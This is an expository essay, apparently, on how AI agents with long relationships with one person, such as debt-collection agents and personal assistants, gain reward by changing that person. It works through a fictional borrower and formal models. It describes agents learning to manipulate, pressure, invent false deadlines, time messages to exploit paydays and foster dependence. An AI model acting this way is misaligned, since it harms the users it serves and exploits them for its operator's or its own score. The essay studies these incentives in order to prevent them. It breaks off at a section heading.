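# Alignment problems of AI agents that manage a long relationship with one person

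## What these agents do and why the length of the relationship matters

A long-relationship agent is an AI agent that deals with one person repeatedly over weeks or months, keeps a memory of them, and can change the terms they get or the demands they face. Lenders use such agents to chase overdue payments and rework loans, and technology companies sell others as personal assistants. The *user* is the person the agent deals with, even when the agent works for somebody else. The *operator* is the firm or public body that deploys the agent and sets its goal. The length of the relationship creates an alignment problem peculiar to these agents. An agent scored over a whole year can raise its score by serving the user well, but also by changing the user, for example by making them more compliant, more reliant or less likely to leave.

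### One borrower over twelve months

Dana, an imaginary borrower, is $2,400 behind on a personal loan after her employer cut her hours. Her lender gives the account to an AI agent, which sends almost every message she gets about the debt for twelve months. Each week the agent decides when to contact her (a text on Tuesday morning, a call the evening before payday), what to say (only the amount owed, a question about what went wrong, a warning), which repayment plan to offer, and when to make a concession.

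Lenders can offer several kinds of concessions, which are worth real money. Huntington's *Payment assistance program options*, a US bank's page for its customers, lists a hardship program that may cut the interest rate and monthly payment, a "re-age" that brings the account up to date without payment of the full overdue sum, a settlement for less than the debt, and fee waivers. The bank may waive fees for customers who call and "show a willingness to work with us". Lenders may also grant forbearance, a temporary pause or reduction of payments during which interest may still build up. By choosing when to grant these concessions, the agent can train Dana as well as help her. Waiving a late fee on her third complaint rewards complaining, while waiving it only when she picks up on the first ring rewards picking up.

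The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For example, if a borrower has missed two payments, gets paid tomorrow and answered the last text, the policy might be to call and offer the six-month plan. The agent's *reward* is the number its designers train or set it to maximize, which in Dana's case is the dollars it collects from her. The *horizon* is the length of time over which they add up the rewards. With a horizon of H months and a reward of r₁ dollars in the first month, r₂ in the second and so on, the agent's score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H.

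Some made-up figures show why H matters. Suppose the agent pressures Dana in the first month and collects 300 dollars. She then avoids the agent and pays 100 a month, for a total of 1,400 over the year. If the agent instead grants two months of forbearance, it collects nothing in those months and then 200 a month for ten months, or 2,000. Under a third policy, the agent spends two months sending friendly check-ins and rewarding prompt replies with small favors. It collects 100 in each of those months, and Dana gets into the habit of paying this lender before she pays for electricity. She then pays 220 a month for ten months, which brings the total to the full 2,400. Her income is the same in all three cases.

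Pressure scores highest over one month but lowest over twelve, which is a good argument for long horizons. But the habit-forming policy scores 400 dollars higher than forbearance, and the whole difference comes from a change in Dana. An *influence incentive* is a gain that the agent can get by changing the user's beliefs, preferences or habits. A *preference shift* is the change itself, in this case a new ranking of Dana's bills that the agent helped to cause. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that no recommender system can addict a user in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually.

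### What lenders had in use by late 2026

By December 2026 AI was starting to handle parts of the loan workout, the process of reconciling late or missed payments. The trade-press report *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes AI arranging payments under the lender's rules and helping borrowers choose a hardship program, while staff review cases where the borrower still can't afford the terms. Two months earlier the payments company PayNearMe had launched an agent for incoming calls and outbound contact. According to Zulovich's *3 primary capabilities of PayNearMe’s AI Servicing and Collections Agent* (2026), it interprets what a customer wants, determines the next step and takes it. Altur, a start-up that collects debts for banks, states on its Y Combinator page that its voice and text agents recovered more than 6 million dollars in their first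 six months in Mexico.

The fullest description of an agent like Dana's is in *The Empathy Paradox in Collections*, which the credit-scoring company FICO wrote to promote its own platform. It describes one system that assesses risk, picks the channel and the moment, words the message, negotiates a plan, sends the reminder and "learns from each outcome". FICO says 3–5% of overdue accounts need a human and infers that roughly 95% of customers find a workable solution, but the second figure does not follow from the first. By FICO's own count, 88% of customers who enter the first stage of collections resolve the debt before it escalates, and some of them probably needed little more than a reminder. A borrower who skips her rent to keep up with a plan never reaches a human either. FICO also describes its 93% figure for kept promises to pay as a rate in one paragraph and an increase in another.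 These figures show that firms are selling the design, but they are little evidence of how well it works. In the field, AI callers have recovered less than human callers, even a year past the due date.

Other vendors split the job between a language model that talks to the customer and an engine that sets the terms. Zowie's *How does voice AI work in debt collection?* (2026) describes an agent that closes binding payment plans on live calls while a separate engine sets every offer, cap and disclosure. In this design, the influence incentive applies to whichever component learns from the money collected. If that is the language model, it can learn which tone gets Dana to pay, even though it controls none of the terms. If it is the engine, it can learn how long she will hold out before she takes a worse plan, without using any persuasive wording.

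The usual safeguard is a hand-off to staff. Gradient Labs' *Hardship assessment and forbearance*, another vendor's page, describes an agent that detects signs of hardship in a call or a missed payment, gathers the borrower's circumstances and applies the lender's forbearance policy. Companies that use Presence, OpenAI's product for deploying agents inside firms, decide what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. In credit unions, according to the trade outlet The Credit Union Connection, automation handles 80% to 90% of requests for payment relief and people take the hard ones. A hand-off protects Dana only if something triggers it. If the agent's score rises with the share of cases it closes alone, it scores better when she doesn't say what would send her to a person.

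### Four features that a single conversation lacks

An agent in a one-off chat has to rely on what persuades people in general. By month nine, Dana's agent has a record of which hour, channel, tone and installment size work on Dana. Before FICO's system opens a conversation, it checks the customer's payment history, how long they have been a customer and whether past arrangements succeeded. It gives a customer with earlier difficulties short installment plans "that match what's worked before". The Paypers' *MessagePay launches AI Pay+ to predict borrower payments* describes a similar tool for credit unions and community banks as part of a wider move away from sorting overdue accounts into broad groups. The stores of data are already large. David reported in *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (2026) that two security flaws in one Indian collections platform exposed 6.6 million accounts and 315,000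 call recordings.

Memory in general-purpose assistants has improved too. OpenAI's own figures put ChatGPT's factual recall at 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% the year before (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*). But recall of facts is less powerful than a record of what influenced someone's behavior. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for agents built around one person's life over time, lists the lack of a structured history of interventions among the limits of today's memory assistants. A collections log is such a history almost by accident, since it records every contact alongside a payment or a missed one.

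The agent can also change the terms Dana is offered. A chatbot rewarded when she accepts a plan can only argue for it, but her lender's agent can hold back the better plan for a week, waive the fee only if she answers the same day, or make the first installment low enough that she accepts and the later ones high. Each of these may also be sensible lending. An outside observer can't tell from a low first installment whether the policy selected it because Dana's work hours will be restored in the spring or because people who have paid once tend to keep paying.

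The effects of the agent's messages can also take months to appear. Most borrowers catch up before they are 30 days late, according to Bits about Money's *The waste stream of consumer finance*, an essay on how lenders work overdue accounts. Those who don't most commonly stop responding for a few months. So the agent may send Dana thirty messages, hear nothing, and then receive 500 dollars. It is statistically hard to tell which message led to the payment, and a system that gets this wrong will repeat the wrong message. The harm also arrives late, and much of it falls outside the lender's records. PYMNTS notes that a borrower who extends a car loan may pay more interest and face additional payments when the term ends. It also reports that almost half of the people who had covered a cash shortfall then had more trouble with the following paycheck or round of bills. If Dana's electricity company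 cuts her off in month seven, nothing in the lender's ledger changes. Because one full trial takes a year, developers also have a reason to avoid training with real people. The substitute is a *simulated user*, a program, often a language model playing a role, that stands in for a person in training or testing.

Finally, it is hard for a borrower to leave. A shopper who dislikes a store's chatbot goes elsewhere, and the store loses sales. Dana cannot move her arrears unless another lender will refinance them, and defaulting will damage her credit record. Her displeasure therefore affects the agent's reward only if it changes what she pays. FICO's case for a gentle tone depends on this link. In its sample dialogue, a customer who misses an 87-dollar payment gets a kind message instead of the old script's threat to suspend her service. She explains that her car broke down and proposes two installments.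 FICO says this kindness protects more revenue. That may well be true, and good for borrowers while it is. But a policy that learned to be gentle because gentleness brings in more money would learn to treat borrowers differently when it doesn't.

### Whose agent it is

Dana might hire an agent of her own. A version of the chatbot Grok now phones businesses for paying subscribers, waits on hold and negotiates their bills, though the subscriber stays legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Other assistants have a more continuous relationship with the user. OpenAI's Dots keep working when the user is away, carry context across ChatGPT, Slack and Teams, and ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Between them, Dots and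 Meta's rival, Muse, can access emails, logins and calendar events, according to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026).

An agent on Dana's side has no stake in the lender's 2,400 dollars and could do her a great deal of good, but it may still be rewarded for shaping her. If the company behind it trains or selects it on renewed subscriptions, its score rises when she stops opening the lender's letters, forgets what rate she pays and feels unable to make the next call herself. This is *dependence*, meaning reliance on the agent that the user finds hard to end, or that weakens their ability to manage without it. Having the agent wait on hold for an hour is reliance without dependence. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) said in May that greater accuracy and personalization could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. That is a forecast about a product people like,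 not evidence that anyone trained it to keep them from leaving. Switching agents also has a different kind of drawback from switching lenders, because a competitor's agent would have to relearn everything the old one had learned about her.

Ding and colleagues would design agents with the opposite aim. They define success as what the person can understand, decide, do and sustain over time, and they don't count engagement or dependence toward it. Their proposal is a research program and has no test results yet. Its central component is a model that predicts how one particular person will respond to alternative interventions, which would also be very useful to a debt collector. The two uses differ in the reward and who sets it. They also differ in how wary Dana is likely to be, because she knows the lender's agent is after her money and has much less reason to distrust the agent she pays for.

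### When influence counts as manipulation

Both agents will influence Dana, and their deployers intend much of that influence. *Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, but definitions differ over what else it requires. Carroll and colleagues separate four notions that these definitions depend on, but do not choose a single definition.

An *incentive* exists when influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training. A causal diagram of the agent's situation would then show a path from its actions, through the person's state, to its reward. The agent may still not act on the incentive, since it may have had too little data or training to find the opportunity. The concept of *intent* is meant to capture systems that reliably do act on it. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning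 or planning about how a behavior affects some objective. They add that attributing intent in this sense doesn't imply anything about machine minds or excuse the system's designers. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. When the person is aware of the influence, they call it persuasion if the person assents and coercion if not. Under one definition they discuss, an action causes *harm* if the person would on balance have been better off without it.

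Three messages to Dana illustrate these ideas. In the first, the agent simply reminds her that her 200-dollar payment is due on Friday and that she can reply to change the date. In the second, it warns her that the hardship plan expires at five o'clock today, although no such deadline exists. In the third, it correctly tells her that the lender may soon report her account as seriously overdue, but it sends the message at seven in the morning on payday because its records show that she pays most readily before her rent goes out.

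| | Plain reminder | False deadline | True warning on payday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Possible, and harmless | Unclear from one message | Yes, if the policy picked the hour for its effect |
| Covertness | Low | High | Open words, hidden timing |
| Harm | Unlikely | Likely | Depends on what the money would have paid for |

Incentive alone cannot define manipulation, because that definition would count the reminder in the top row as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection with a tutoring system that chooses the order of math exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without that incentive.

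US law already forbids debt collectors to deceive people with false deadlines, and anyone can catch this one by comparing the message with the lender's actual rules. Intent is harder to establish. A language model may have produced the sentence without any planning, because collection scripts in its training data are full of such sentences. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation and note that accounts of it generally require an intention to create a false belief. On that reading, a falsehood that a model merely imitated would not be deception, though Dana would be just as misled and just as short of rent. A definition that excludes this message seems too narrow for protecting borrowers, even if it has merits in philosophy.

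The payday warning is the hard case to judge, and it is the one that a long relationship makes possible. The warning is entirely true, but that alone does not make it acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes. Dana knows that the lender wants payment and can read the warning for herself, but she cannot see why it came at seven. It is also unclear whether the warning harmed her. If she would otherwise have spent the money on something trivial and lost her credit standing, the warning helped her. If she paid the lender with money she needed for rent and her landlord began eviction, it did not. The answer depends on what Dana would have done without the message. Her state before the agent's first call is a poor guide to that, because people's habits change over a year whether or not an agent is trying to influence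 them.

Intent is easier to test for than harm in this case. Carroll and colleagues review several approaches, including changing the agent's causal situation to see whether its behavior adapts in a way that preserves its influence. For Dana's agent, a tester could move the payday in a copy of her records from Friday to Wednesday. If the warning moves to Wednesday at seven, the policy is timing it for when she has money and has not yet paid her rent, which a transcript of a single call would not reveal.

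## Formal models of when an agent gains by changing the person

The payday test can only catch an agent that has already learned to time its warnings. Designers can check earlier whether such timing would increase the agent's reward, because that depends on the reward they set and on what the agent can change. They usually do this with a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a mathematical description of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly. An MDP has four parts. The state describes the situation at one moment, for example that Dana is two payments behind and gets paid tomorrow. The actions are the things the agent may do in that state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action,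 so if a promise Dana broke in March still matters in June, the June state has to include it. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon.

An ordinary MDP has a single, fixed reward function. That works for chess, where checkmate is equally good in every game. It works less well when the reward function represents a person's judgment, because the agent's actions may change that judgment. For example, Dana may welcome a reminder call in January but dread one by October, possibly because of the calls she received in between.

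### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the MDP to cover this case. Their Dynamic Reward MDP is a tuple of five items, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as Dana's balance and the days until payday.
- Θ is the set of ways in which the person might judge what happens. Each member, written θ, is a "cognitive state", which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
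- A is the set of actions.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given where both stood at step t and the action aₜ.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward for a step as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it. Each θ has its own reward function.

The agent influences the person through T, because the person's next cognitive state depends partly on the agent's action. The family of reward functions makes it possible to ask how Dana in January would judge a call she gets in October, which an ordinary MDP cannot express.

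Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with an inaction policy, which always does nothing, to separate the agent's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes the person's judgments develop differently than they would under inaction. Inaction is hard to define for a lender. If the agent stopped writing to Dana, a clerk might call her, the lender might sue, or nobody might contact her at all, and each of these gives a different baseline.

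Once θ can move, "maximize the total reward" is no longer a complete instruction, because somebody has to decide which θ scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The *real-time-reward* objective scores each step by the judgment the person holds at that step:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The *initial-reward* objective scores every step by the judgment the person held at the start:

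R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Both objectives resemble common practice. Many recommender systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, usually clicks or another sign of engagement. A click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so these systems pursue something close to the real-time objective. A developer who learns what a user wants and then trains an agent against that fixed record pursues something close to the initial-reward objective.

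If Dana rates her assistant every month and those ratings are its reward, the assistant has a strictly real-time objective. The lender's agent maximizes dollars, which are not Dana's judgment of anything. But like clicks, the dollars depend on her state of mind in the month she pays them, so this agent can also change θ now to collect more later. Its reward doesn't include the judgment of any version of Dana, whereas with the assistant one can at least argue about which version should count.

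### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example in the 2024 paper, at each step the system either shows a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in an influenced cognitive state, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's natural and influenced selves judge these two actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
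| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even in a future where he has come to believe it, while influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of numbers, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system pursues the real-time objective. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, which Bob judges in his natural state, and gains 100 at each later step. Its total over H steps is 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 versus 0), but influencing Bob is better over three (100 versus 30) and over twelve (1,000 versus 120). At any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Every rating he gives after the first step is sincere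 and favorable, so a user satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem.

A defender of the real-time objective could argue that the reward values are wrong, because if natural Bob truly dreaded that future, he should have rated it far enough below −100 to cancel all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in turn, and that this escalation would never end. They add that summing the rewards assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute. The second reply is stronger, because a careful way of measuring rewards might stop the escalation but would not show that the two Bobs' points are equivalent.

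The model can establish that an agent gains by changing someone, but not whether the change is bad. In a variant of the example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she is energized. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way, even though many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories.

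Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model and argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. That seems right as a general claim, but it does little to reassure a borrower. Opening the lender's letters and paying the lender before the electricity company are both habits that raise collections, so a reward in dollars favors both. Kanwal and Tran propose describing preferences in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values, and checking whether a change in one layer brings it into conflict with another. Paying the lender first might satisfy Dana's wish for the messages to stop but undermine her goal of keeping the house warm. They sketch several ways to measure such conflict but have not tried them on people.

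### How scoring by first preferences locks them in

If the problem comes from counting influenced Bob's preferences, the obvious fix is to count only the preferences Bob starts with. Under this initial-reward objective, a system that starts with natural Bob does nothing at every step, which seems right.

The result depends entirely on when the developer measures Bob's preferences. If the developer measures them after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, showing him the material scores 100 at every step, however he feels about it later. Even if he returns to his natural state by chance and no longer wants the material, the best policy is still to show it, which makes him a conspiracy theorist again, because his current preferences don't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Measuring again periodically may not help, because people who have been kept in a state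 often report that they want to stay in it.

The same paper analyzes a case in which a robot helps a person play Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. The player enjoys some tasks more than others, and doing a task makes her like it more. Suppose she initially cares only about delivering plates of soup. A robot scored on her initial preferences gains by physically blocking her from putting onions in a pot, even when adding them would help the team, because she might come to like it. A robot scored on real-time reward instead gains by steering her toward onions, blocking the plates until she switches tasks. Each plate of soup needs three onions, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy.

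Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also drive the person away from the preferences it was meant to protect. Derek, a character that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that scores outcomes by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points at each step when scored by his new preferences.

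Lock-in might start if Dana, during a bad first week with her assistant, tells it that she never wants to see another letter from the lender, and the developer trains it to satisfy that wish. By month nine she is back at full hours and has started to wonder about her balance. An assistant still scored on her first-week wish gets a higher score if she stops wondering.

### Pressure and honest dealing in dollars

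Bob's example needs only three steps because his influenced self is so enthusiastic. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible cognitive states, starts in one, and moves permanently to the other if the agent takes a certain action. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that is optimal for the real-time objective will cause the change. This is because any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every step.

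In an example with invented figures, an agent can collect 100 dollars a month from a borrower by dealing with her honestly. If it pressures her instead, it collects 60 dollars in the first month, because she resents the pressure, and 120 in each later month, because she has become compliant. Over H months, honest dealing yields 100H dollars and pressure yields 60 + 120(H − 1), or 120H − 60. Pressure yields less over two months (180 dollars against 200), the same over three (300 dollars), and more over four or longer. Over twelve months, it yields 1,380 dollars against 1,200.

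So far the borrower puts up with anything. Now let her leave for good with a fixed chance q after each pressured month, whether by refinancing, going bankrupt or never paying again. She pays in a given month only if she has stayed through all the earlier ones, so pressing every month is worth, on average,

60 + 120 × [(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^(H−1)].

| Months | Honest dealing | Pressure, nobody leaves | Pressure, 2% leave each month | Pressure, 5% leave each month |
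|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 180 | 178 | 174 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 293 | 282 |
| 4 | 400 | 420 | 406 | 385 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,380 | 1,232 | 1,043 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 2,820 | 2,245 | 1,639 |

Over a year, pressuring borrowers still brings in more revenue than not pressuring them if their monthly chance of leaving is 2%, but much less if it is 5%. The break-even point is about 2.5%, at which an operator could lose roughly a quarter of the pressured borrowers by the end of the year without its revenue falling.

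The column for 2% also shows why there is no simple rule about horizons. Pressure is the better policy at every horizon from four months to fifteen, but the worse one from sixteen on, when the borrowers it has driven away cost more than the compliant ones bring in. Carroll and colleagues find that influence can benefit the agent over a medium horizon but not over a short or a very long one. They also construct a contrived case in which each step added to the horizon reverses whether influence benefits the agent.

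The table compares only two policies, but an agent could mix them. Suppose the relationship ends after 24 months, as a loan might, and the borrower reacts to pressure in the same way whenever it begins. At a 2% chance of leaving, the agent can deal honestly for 14 months and then press for the last ten. This earns about $2,438, compared with $2,400 from dealing honestly throughout, because there is less future income to lose near the end. An agent that made a new 24-month plan every month would instead keep postponing the pressure, because each new plan would schedule it 14 months ahead. Carroll and colleagues distinguish these two meanings of "horizon", the length of the whole episode and how far ahead the agent plans. A developer who reports only "24 months" leaves it unclear which one applies.

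### What kind of leaving restrains the agent

The 5% column assumes that the borrower is equally likely to leave after every pressured month. Suppose instead that one borrower in twenty leaves after the first pressured month and the other nineteen never leave. Pressing for a year then earns 60 + 0.95 × 1,320, or 1,314 dollars on average, more than honest dealing does. The share leaving after the first month is still 5%, but the conclusion is reversed, and a longer horizon increases the advantage of pressure.

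*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) proves a general version of this contrast. In its model, a platform chooses how hard to push a user at each step, for instance how many emails to send, and the user quits forever if a push exceeds a hidden tolerance. Let r(x) be the reward from a push of strength x, and F(x) the probability that a user's tolerance lies below x. If each user has one fixed tolerance, the best policy is to repeat the x that maximizes r(x)(1 − F(x)). This x does not depend on the discount factor γ, which measures how much the platform values future rewards, because a user who survives the first push will survive every identical push after it.

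If the user's tolerance is drawn afresh at each step, the best push strength x maximizes r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x))), so the platform's patience, γ, now matters. Every push risks ending the relationship, which gives a platform that values the future reason to push more gently. Real borrowers probably fall between this case and a fixed tolerance, since they have a stable temperament but changing moods. For that mixture, Johari and Schmit find that the best policy generally pushes harder over time. In debt collection, this would mean starting politely and escalating for as long as the borrower stays. However, their model assumes that the platform cannot alter a user's tolerance, so it covers users leaving but not changes in their preferences.

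Departures also make an operator's own records harder to interpret. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender whose users are of unknown types and may leave whenever they dislike a recommendation. In one example, 40% of users prefer category 1 and 60% prefer category 2. The best policy recommends category 2 for the first several rounds, then switches permanently to category 1. It switches because the users who remain are more likely to prefer category 1, although no user's taste has changed. Similarly, average payments from pressured borrowers may rise because the agent has made them compliant or because the defiant ones have left, and the operator can't tell which from monthly averages alone.

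How easily people can leave is therefore central, and the agent may be able to change it. In the table, lowering the monthly chance of leaving from 5% to 2% makes pressure a winning policy over a year instead of a losing one. A lender's agent might lower that chance by making refinancing seem hopeless. Dana's own assistant might do so without any hostile message, by becoming the only place where she can make sense of her financial history.

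### Tracing the path through the person

The arithmetic needs figures that a designer rarely has before deployment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs only a map of what affects what. This map, called a *causal influence diagram*, is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its reward (called "utility" in the paper), and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow pointing to a decision means that the agent can observe whatever the arrow comes from. Any other arrow means that one thing affects another.

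For the lender's agent, the decision node is the choice of policy. One arrow runs from that node directly to the dollars collected, because waiving a fee changes what Dana owes. A second runs from the node to Dana's payment habits, and a third runs from those habits to the dollars collected.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if controlling X is a means to its reward. This is the case if the agent could change its expected reward by choosing its effect on X separately from all its other effects. Formally, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] must hold for every optimal policy, where U is the reward and E is the expected value. X_d is the value X would take if the agent did d instead, with everything else left as it would be under the optimal policy.

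In the pressure example with no exit, the agent earns 1,380 dollars by pressing for twelve months. If the agent applied the same pressure but the borrower had the habits that honest dealing would have left her with, she would never become compliant. She would pay 60 dollars every month, and the total would fall to 720. The difference of 660 dollars comes entirely from her compliance, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on it.

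Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The lender's agent would collect more if Dana earned more, but it has no such incentive on her wages because no arrow runs from its decision to her employer. Her habits do lie on such a chain. In the paper's example, the chain runs from a recommender's posts through the user's opinions to clicks. The recommender may gain by making the user more predictable, since it can be easier to guess what an emotional user will click on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that remember their users, which may gain by steering a person's preferences into more predictable states. For example, a lender's agent that could predict Dana perfectly would never offer her a concession it didn't need to make.

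Designers who draw a causal diagram of an agent can easily leave out the arrows that run through the person. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about university politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob saw his friends in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, yet an article on federal politics will probably appeal only to Alice. The clicks therefore depend on something the records leave out, and the articles can change it. Adding the user's hidden opinions to the diagram reveals a path from action through person to reward, although no engineer put opinions into the system. A debt collector's log has the same gap, since two borrowers who paid on three successive Fridays look alike in it even if one got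 her work hours back and the other stopped buying her medication.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge three limits of the method. It covers a single decision, though choosing a whole policy can count as one. It requires knowing the causal relationships in advance. And it cannot measure how strong an incentive is. The diagram is the same for a borrower with a 2% chance of leaving as for one with a 5% chance, although the agent gains from pressuring only one of them. So even when the diagram contains a path, one must calculate whether the agent gains.

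The definition also leaves out side effects. An agent scored only on how many borrowers it contacts each day may make Dana anxious with its calls, but her anxiety does not raise its score, so it has no instrumental control incentive on her state of mind. Under the broader definition that Carroll and colleagues use, the objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes her anxious. The broader definition is therefore better for predicting what will happen to Dana, although the narrow one is better for identifying what an agent is trying to achieve.

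### Three premises and how far they hold

The argument that an agent in a long relationship with a user will come to change that user depends on three assumptions: the agent can affect the user, its reward depends on the user's later state, and its training finds the strategy of changing the user.

A text message may not change anyone very much. Dana's rent, health and family all weigh more with her than a lender's agent does, and Carroll and colleagues (2023) accept in their paper on manipulation that a system with little effect on people probably has little incentive to change them. But small effects may add up if they all push the same way. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) report that simulated AI agents changed human goals drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated humans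 are simple learning programs, so this is evidence about how small pushes add up, not about how far a real borrower would move. The psychology that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that a person deciding which of five overdue bills to pay is among the easiest to move, because making a choice changes later preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, and scarcity draws attention toward immediate relief.

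A better objection is that Dana can train the agent too, by ignoring threats and answering polite offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who tries this with an algorithm that maximizes engagement. Her deliberate side decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive side determines how long she stays. If a tempting item holds her for ten minutes and a worthwhile one for five, she must open the tempting one less than half the time before the algorithm does better by offering the other. By the same reasoning, with the figures of 120 and 100 dollars, a compliant borrower would have to refuse more than one pressured demand in six. With each refusal she accepts some harm now, perhaps a late fee, in return for better treatment later. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, and that those who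 don't end up serving its objective instead. A small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click to show dislike, reduces how far ahead she needs to look. Someone who must choose between rent and a loan payment this Friday will still find it hard to accept a late fee for better treatment months later.

The premise about later reward is the easiest for an operator to make false. If the agent's score for each message is whatever Dana pays within a week, a habit that raises her payments in the fall adds nothing to a score in June, so shortening the agent's horizon is one proposed remedy. But some influence raises the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a recommender with a single-step horizon prefers because it gets a click now, even though it reduces trust later. Selecting among trained agents can also reintroduce a long horizon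 without anyone noticing. A lender might train ten versions of an agent on weekly payments and keep the one with the best results for the year. No version was trained to look beyond a week, but the lender has selected for whatever raised the annual total, including changes in borrowers. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite work by Krueger and co-authors on this kind of effect in population-based training, where developers train many copies of a system side by side and derive new ones from the most successful.

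Training might not find the strategy at all. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues lists four obstacles: too little data, too little training, too small a model, and a search that settles on a merely decent policy. Any of these could hold back a collections agent. In the example, pressure looks like a mistake for the first three months, so a learner that judged by early results would drop it. The difficulty of finding the strategy is probably the best reason to think that many agents now in use do not manipulate borrowers in this way, but it offers no protection once they learn more. A large lender has hundreds of thousands of accounts to learn from, and simulated users can supply as many practice years as a developer is willing to pay for. A standard learning algorithm did find such a strategy in a small simulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans ran. However, the simulated users were built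 so that their opinions could be shifted, and a strategy learned on them will work on Dana only if she can be shifted in the same way.

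## Proposed ways to remove the incentive

An agent gains by changing a person only if it can affect her and its reward depends on what she later does. Most proposed remedies change the reward. A designer can stop counting later results, have an overseer judge them in advance, exclude those that come from changing the person, or penalize the agent for such changes. A blunter remedy restricts what the agent may do instead.

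### Shortening the horizon

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of a shorter horizon. The agent can't learn some forms of influence, because an agent trained to look two steps ahead never carries out a plan that needs five. Other forms no longer increase its reward, because the gain comes after the horizon ends. But a short horizon also leaves out later harm that would have lowered the reward, so it favors clickbait.

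Dana's case shows the same problem, since an agent that looks one month ahead pressures her for a quick 300 dollars. A longer horizon doesn't lead the agent to forbearance, which would give her time to pay. Over three months, pressure collects 500 dollars, friendly check-ins that build a habit of paying collect 420, and forbearance collects 200. Over four months, the check-ins collect the most, with 640 dollars against 600 for pressure and 400 for forbearance, and they stay ahead at every longer horizon. A lender that adjusts only the horizon will therefore either frighten Dana or train her to pay.

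A short horizon also makes the agent worse at its job. An agent scored month by month has no incentive to pause payments in March so that Dana can catch up in June. Someone has to provide that long-term planning in another way.

### Approval in place of later results

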